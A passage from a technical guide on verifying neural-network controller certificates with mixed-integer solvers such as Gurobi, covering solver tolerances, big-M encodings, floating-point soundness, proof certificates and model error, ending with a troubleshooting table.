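| OPTIMAL | counterexample found | the condition holds if the upper bound is negative |
| CUTOFF | does not arise | the condition holds if the cutoff was zero or lower |
| TIME_LIMIT, NODE_LIMIT, MEM_LIMIT | nothing, unless there is a solution to check | read the upper bound |
| USER_OBJ_LIMIT | does not arise | the condition holds if the upper bound reached a negative limit |
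| INF_OR_UNBD | set `DualReductions` to 0 and solve again | the same |
| NUMERIC | nothing | nothing |

The limit in the USER_OBJ_LIMIT row can save time. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* describes `BestBdStop`, a setting that ends the run once the bound reaches a chosen value. Setting it to $-0.001$ stops the search as soon as the bound establishes the condition with a margin of $0.001$.

The solver can also return INFEASIBLE for a trivial reason, such as bounds on a ReLU that exclude every input or a safe set $V(x)\le0$ that contains no states. To rule this out, the engineer can delete the constraint that describes the violation and solve again. If the program still has no solution, the safe set is empty or the encoding is wrong.

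### Strict inequalities

Because solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, Yang and colleagues search for states with $V(x)\le0$ and $h(x)\ge0$ instead of $h(x)>0$, and treat forward invariance in the same way. This is sound because it can only add candidate counterexamples, but it rejects some valid certificates. They consider these false alarms rare and say that they occur only where both quantities in the condition are zero. However, a state deep inside the safe set, where $V(x)<0$, also triggers one if its next state lands exactly on the boundary.

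The exact value function of a policy always fails this test if its safe set has a boundary in the state space. It satisfies $V(x)=\max\{h(x),V(f(x,\pi(x)))\}$, so wherever $V(x)=0$, either $h(x)$ or the value at the next state is also zero. A certificate that passes must therefore mark a slightly smaller set, which Yang and colleagues obtain by fine-tuning. They note that numerical tolerances require a margin anyway. If the solver accepts $h(x)=-0.000001$ as satisfying $h(x)\ge0$, $h$ must stay below $-0.000001$ for the solver to report "infeasible".

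Dai and colleagues verify a positivity condition for the Lyapunov function $L$ that allows equality only at the goal state $x^*$:

$$L(x)\ge\epsilon_1|R(x-x^*)|_1.$$

They prove that any piecewise linear function that satisfies the weaker condition can be scaled to satisfy the stronger one. On a bounded region, the ratio of $L$ to the right-hand side has a positive minimum, and dividing $L$ by that minimum gives the scaled function. For example, if $L=0.2|x|$ and the right-hand side is $0.5|x|$, the ratio is 0.4, and $L/0.4=0.5|x|$.

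Their test still leaves a small gap near the goal. The maximum violation can't be negative, because the goal itself gives zero, and in practice they stop once the maximum is of the order of $10^{-6}$. If $\tau$ is that remaining violation, the solver has shown only that

$$L(x_+)\le(1-\epsilon_2)L(x)+\tau.$$

Repeating this step brings $L$ down to about $\tau/\epsilon_2$, not to zero. With $\tau=10^{-6}$ and an illustrative $\epsilon_2=0.01$, the proof shows convergence only to the set where $L\le0.0001$.

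Chen and colleagues exclude a small box around the goal from the solver's check and use a separate eigenvalue check for the inside. If $L$ is quadratic and the dynamics are linear, halving $x$ divides the change in $L$ by four, so if $L$ falls everywhere on the edge of the box, it also falls everywhere inside except at the goal. Both this scaling argument and the eigenvalue check require the whole box to lie within a single linear piece of the closed-loop system.

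Excluding a box doesn't guarantee that the maximum will be well below zero. In the double integrator example, the maximum is negative but closer to zero than Gurobi's default constraint tolerance, so expressing the state in different units would make the result more convincing.

### How tolerances become errors

According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the default tolerance is $10^{-6}$ for constraints and $10^{-5}$ for integrality. A binary variable $\delta$ with the value 0.00001 therefore counts as zero. In the constraint $y\le M\delta$ with $M=1{,}000{,}000$, this value lets $y$ reach 10 when $y$ should be zero. With $M=1{,}000$, the error is at most 0.01.

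The same thing happens in the big-M encoding of a ReLU. If the engineer enters $\pm1{,}000{,}000$ as the input range, the solver can return an output of 10 for an input of $-5$. With a range of $\pm10$, the error is at most 0.0001 plus the constraint tolerance.

This kind of error can grow even when the weights are moderate. Gurobi's documentation gives an example in which a chain of six constraints, each with a coefficient of 10, replaces a single coefficient of $10^6$. A violation of $10^{-6}$ at one end of the chain still becomes an error of 1 at the other. A deep network has a similar structure, since each layer can amplify the errors of the layer before it.

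Integrality errors enlarge the set of solutions, so their direct effect is to allow false counterexamples. False proofs have other causes, such as invalid bounds or rounding that makes the solver discard a region. To show how serious rounding errors can be, Gurobi randomly rescaled the variables of an ordinary linear program, which would not change the optimum in exact arithmetic. The solver still reported the correct optimum, though with warnings, when the factors went up to $10^7$, but when they went up to $10^8$ it stopped after 0.01 seconds and reported "infeasible or unbounded". In a search for counterexamples, a carelessly written script would record that result as a proof. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude.

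*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an adversary can systematically exploit numerical errors in some neural network verifiers. It warned that none of the complete verifiers using floating-point arithmetic at the time provided a guarantee.

### A margin that covers the product

The deployed network rounds its results as well. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about the full-precision network therefore doesn't cover the deployed one. The result of a floating-point calculation depends on the number of bits and the order of the operations. In single precision, for example, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1.

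In a condition with products, an error in one factor is multiplied by the size of the other. If the deployed network computes $a$ and $b$, and the encoded network computes $a+e_a$ and $b+e_b$, the difference between the two products is

$$(a+e_a)(b+e_b)-ab=a\,e_b+b\,e_a+e_ae_b.$$

Suppose that $|a|\le A$ and $|b|\le B$, and that neither factor is off by more than $e$. The solver adds an error of its own, because it enforces $w=ab$ only to within the feasibility tolerance $\tau$, as Gurobi's *Quadratic Constraints* notes. The total error of $n$ products is then at most

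$$\mu=n\big[(A+B)e+e^2+\tau\big].$$

For eight products, as in the Q-network of Li and colleagues, with all factors between $-2$ and $2$, $e=10^{-5}$ and $\tau=10^{-6}$, the formula gives $\mu\approx0.00033$. If the factors could reach 200, the same errors would give $\mu\approx0.032$. In a plain sum of the sixteen outputs, the error would be at most 0.00016 in both cases.

To cover this error in the forward invariance check, the engineer loosens both inequalities and searches for

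$$Q(x,u)\le\mu,\qquad Q(x',u')\ge-\mu.$$

Every real counterexample in the deployed network satisfies these loosened inequalities, so if the program has no solution, the network has no counterexample. For the second evaluation of $Q$, $e$ must also include any effect of rounding in the next state and the policy. Loosening the inequalities also gives some protection against rounding inside the solver, but it does not make the solver's arithmetic rigorous.

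The certificate then needs a wider margin, because the solver's integrality tolerance lets binaries differ slightly from 0 or 1. Suppose the last hidden layer of each branch has 32 ReLUs with input bounds of $\pm10$, and the output weights are at most 0.5 in magnitude. In the worst case, binaries that are off by $10^{-5}$ shift each factor by $32\cdot0.5\cdot10\cdot10^{-5}=0.0016$, and the formula gives an error of about 0.05 in $Q$. Bounds ten times as wide would raise it to about 0.5. Tightening the bounds is usually a better way to reduce this error than tightening the tolerances, because Gurobi warns that a tighter tolerance on quadratic constraints can increase running times dramatically.

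### Testing the program and the solver

The engineer should rerun every counterexample through the original network and, where possible, the original dynamics, using only the state and control that the solver returns and recomputing everything else. If the recomputed values narrowly satisfy the safety condition, the cause is probably a tolerance. If they are far from the solver's values, comparing the two layer by layer shows where the encoding first goes wrong. An encoding that only encloses a product produces false counterexamples by design, so the engineer should compare $w$ with $ab$ first in that case. In its reply to Liu, Gurobi also recommends checking how far a solution violates the constraints, bounds and integrality conditions, as well as its status.

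Replaying counterexamples can't reveal a state that the program has wrongly excluded. To look for such states, the engineer can remove the violation constraints, fix the state and control to sampled values, and solve the program for each sample. Every sample must be feasible, and the program's outputs must match the network's. Samples near the corners of the state space are especially useful, because neurons often come closest to their bounds there.

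Every operation that computes the neuron bounds should round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A neuron whose computed lower bound is $10^{-9}$ should count as unstable, since a rounding error could have made the bound positive. If a solver computed the bounds, the engineer should use its proven bound instead of the best value it found. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* recommends the same care for all the arithmetic that produces the program, together with a solver that rounds in the safe direction. Solvers with exact rational arithmetic are another option, but their results apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. With a quantised network, which computes with a small set of fixed values, the deployed computation can match the verified one.

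The engineer can easily check a verdict by solving again with a feasibility tolerance of $10^{-9}$. According to Gurobi, either verdict, feasible or infeasible, can be legitimate for a program at the edge of feasibility. For example, the constraints $x\le0$ and $x\ge10^{-10}$ have no common solution, but $x=0$ satisfies both within the default tolerance. The solver accepts such points if it reaches them but does not search for them, so the verdict may depend on the algorithm or on presolve (the simplifications the solver makes before the search). If the verdict changes when the engineer switches presolve off, the program needs a wider margin or better scaling.

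Finally, the whole procedure should fail on a network with a known defect. Take the earlier certificate $V(x)=|x|-1$ with the constraint function $h(x)=|x|-2$ on $[-3,3]$. Three extra ReLUs can subtract a narrow triangular bump from $V$:

$$16\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.4)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.6)\big].$$

The bump is 1.6 high at $x=2.5$ and zero outside $[2.4,2.6]$. It lowers $V(2.5)$ from 1.5 to $-0.1$, although $h(2.5)=0.5$, so the verifier must return a counterexample near 2.5. The engineer has to recompute the neuron bounds for the altered network because the test also checks this step. The test is stronger with several bumps in different places, including some that cause violations only slightly above the margin.

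Tests on problems with known answers have found wrong verdicts from other verification tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers for ordinary program code, including PeSCo and CBMC, on 912 cases. In one configuration, PeSCo declared 46 properties true and was wrong about 27 of them. CBMC made no such mistake, but in one configuration it wrongly reported violations in 121 cases. These tools work differently from a mixed-integer solver, so their error rates don't apply to it.

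### How far proof certificates reach

A claim that no counterexample exists is hard to check independently, unlike a counterexample itself. A proof certificate is a record that a small separate program can check, so readers don't have to trust the solver.

For a linear program, the record is a list of nonnegative weights, one for each inequality, called a Farkas certificate. If the weighted sum of the inequalities cancels every variable and leaves a contradiction such as $0\le-0.5$, the program has no solution. Suppose the claim is that $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ stays below 1.5 on $[-1,1]$. A counterexample needs $y\ge1.5$, and there are two cases.

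- If the ReLU is on, $y\le x$, $x\le1$ and $-y\le-1.5$ add up to $0\le-0.5$.
- If the ReLU is off, $y\le0$ and $-y\le-1.5$ add up to $0\le-1.5$.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the complete proof as a tree that mirrors the solver's search, with one such list at each leaf. Marabou, a verifier that combines SMT solving with linear programming, produces these trees for several piecewise linear activations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou itself. An external checker would have to be more reliable, and ideally would be proved sound. Proof size is another limit, because the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

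*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines certificates with rational weights, which a checker can verify in exact arithmetic. The certificates cover infeasible leaves and the steps where a verifier derives a tighter bound or a new cut. For an infeasible linear program with $d$ variables, at most $d+1$ of the weights need to be nonzero, which keeps each certificate short.

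As described, these methods do not cover the constraint $w=ab$. Gokavarapu assumes a linear specification, and Marabou's proofs are for piecewise linear activations. The extension seems manageable, however, because spatial branch and bound also ends in linear programs. Recall the proof that $ab\le1.5$ for $a=1+x$ and $b=1-x$. On the half where $a\ge1$, the checker would

1. derive $b\le1$ from $a\ge1$ and $a+b=2$;
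2. recompute the McCormick inequality $w\le a+b-1$ from the ranges of $a$ and $b$;
3. combine it with $a+b=2$ and $w\ge1.5$ to get $0\le-0.5$.

An engineer who needs a certificate and has no such checker could use binary expansion with McCormick bounds on the remainder instead. Every leaf is then an ordinary linear program, so the existing kinds of certificate apply in principle. The checker must also confirm that the linear encoding encloses the product.

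### When the proof is right but the model is wrong

Even an exact certificate is no guarantee for a system that behaves differently from its model. Dai and colleagues saw this with their 3D quadrotor. The network that imitated its dynamics had a mean squared error of around $10^{-4}$, compared with about $10^{-6}$ in their other examples. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. The Lyapunov function always decreased in simulations with the learned dynamics, but it sometimes increased when they simulated the physical equations from the same starting states.

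The quadrotor still reached its goal in every simulation they report. They note that when an engineer designs a linear controller for a linearised model, its Lyapunov function can also rise under the full equations. That makes the result less alarming, but the decrease condition was false for the system they wanted to control, so the proof did not guarantee that system would converge.

To extend the proof to the real system, the engineer needs a bound $d$ that holds for every state and control in the region and limits the distance between the true next state and the predicted one. The average error is not enough. The engineer can get a bound by dividing the region into small boxes and using bound propagation on the difference between the physical equations and the learned network.

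The simplest way to use the bound is to treat the model error as a disturbance that the solver can choose:

$$x'=\hat f(x,u)+e,\qquad -d\le e_i\le d,$$

where $\hat f$ is the model. This adds one continuous variable for each state and no binaries. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the model's next state was $0.7x$ and the safe set was $[-1,1]$. The true next state can then be as large as $0.7+d$, so forward invariance holds for the real system if $d\le0.3$. If the condition contains products, the disturbance also widens the ranges of the factors at the next state, and the solver may need more splits.

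For a Lyapunov function, suppose that moving the state by a distance $r$ changes $L$ by at most $Kr$. A model error of $d$ then raises $L(x_+)$ by at most $Kd$, so

$$L(x_+)\le(1-\epsilon_2)L(x)+Kd.$$

This inequality has the same form as the one for solver tolerances, and it proves convergence only to the set where $L\le Kd/\epsilon_2$. A mean squared error of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. If the largest error $d$ were also 0.01, then with illustrative values of $K=1$ and $\epsilon_2=0.01$, $L$ might stay as high as 1. Under the same assumptions, a mean squared error of $10^{-6}$ would lower this limit to 0.1. If the limit exceeds the level that defines the certified region, the bound doesn't even show that the system stays in the region.

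Proving convergence all the way to the goal requires more than a constant error bound. A bound that shrinks in proportion to the distance from the goal is enough if it is small enough compared with the rate of decrease. Dai and colleagues' model helps because it subtracts the network's output at the goal, which makes the goal an exact equilibrium of the model. The engineer still has to show that the slopes of the model and the real system are close there.

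### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample vanishes by a tiny amount on replay | non-strict inequality or tolerance | fine-tune for a margin, or solve again at $10^{-9}$ |
| Solver's ReLU outputs differ clearly from the network's | big-M values too large, or an encoding error | compare layer by layer; tighten the bounds; try indicator constraints or Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* setting |
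| Solver's $w$ differs from $ab$ | McCormick relaxation too loose | split the factor ranges or add digits |
| "Infeasible" almost immediately | invalid bounds or an empty safe set | remove the violation constraint and test with sampled states |
| Verdict changes with presolve or tolerances | program at the edge of feasibility, or poor scaling | change the units, narrow the coefficient range and widen the margin |
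| Time limit with a positive upper bound and no counterexample | loose relaxation or too large a region | tighten the factor ranges and divide the state space |
| Lyapunov maximum stays near $10^{-6}$ | equality at the goal | exclude a small box and prove the inside separately |
| Deliberately broken network passes | wrong sign, missing constraint or old neuron bounds | fix the encoding and repeat all earlier proofs |
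| Verified certificate rises in a physical simulation | model error | bound the error and add it to the condition as a disturbance |
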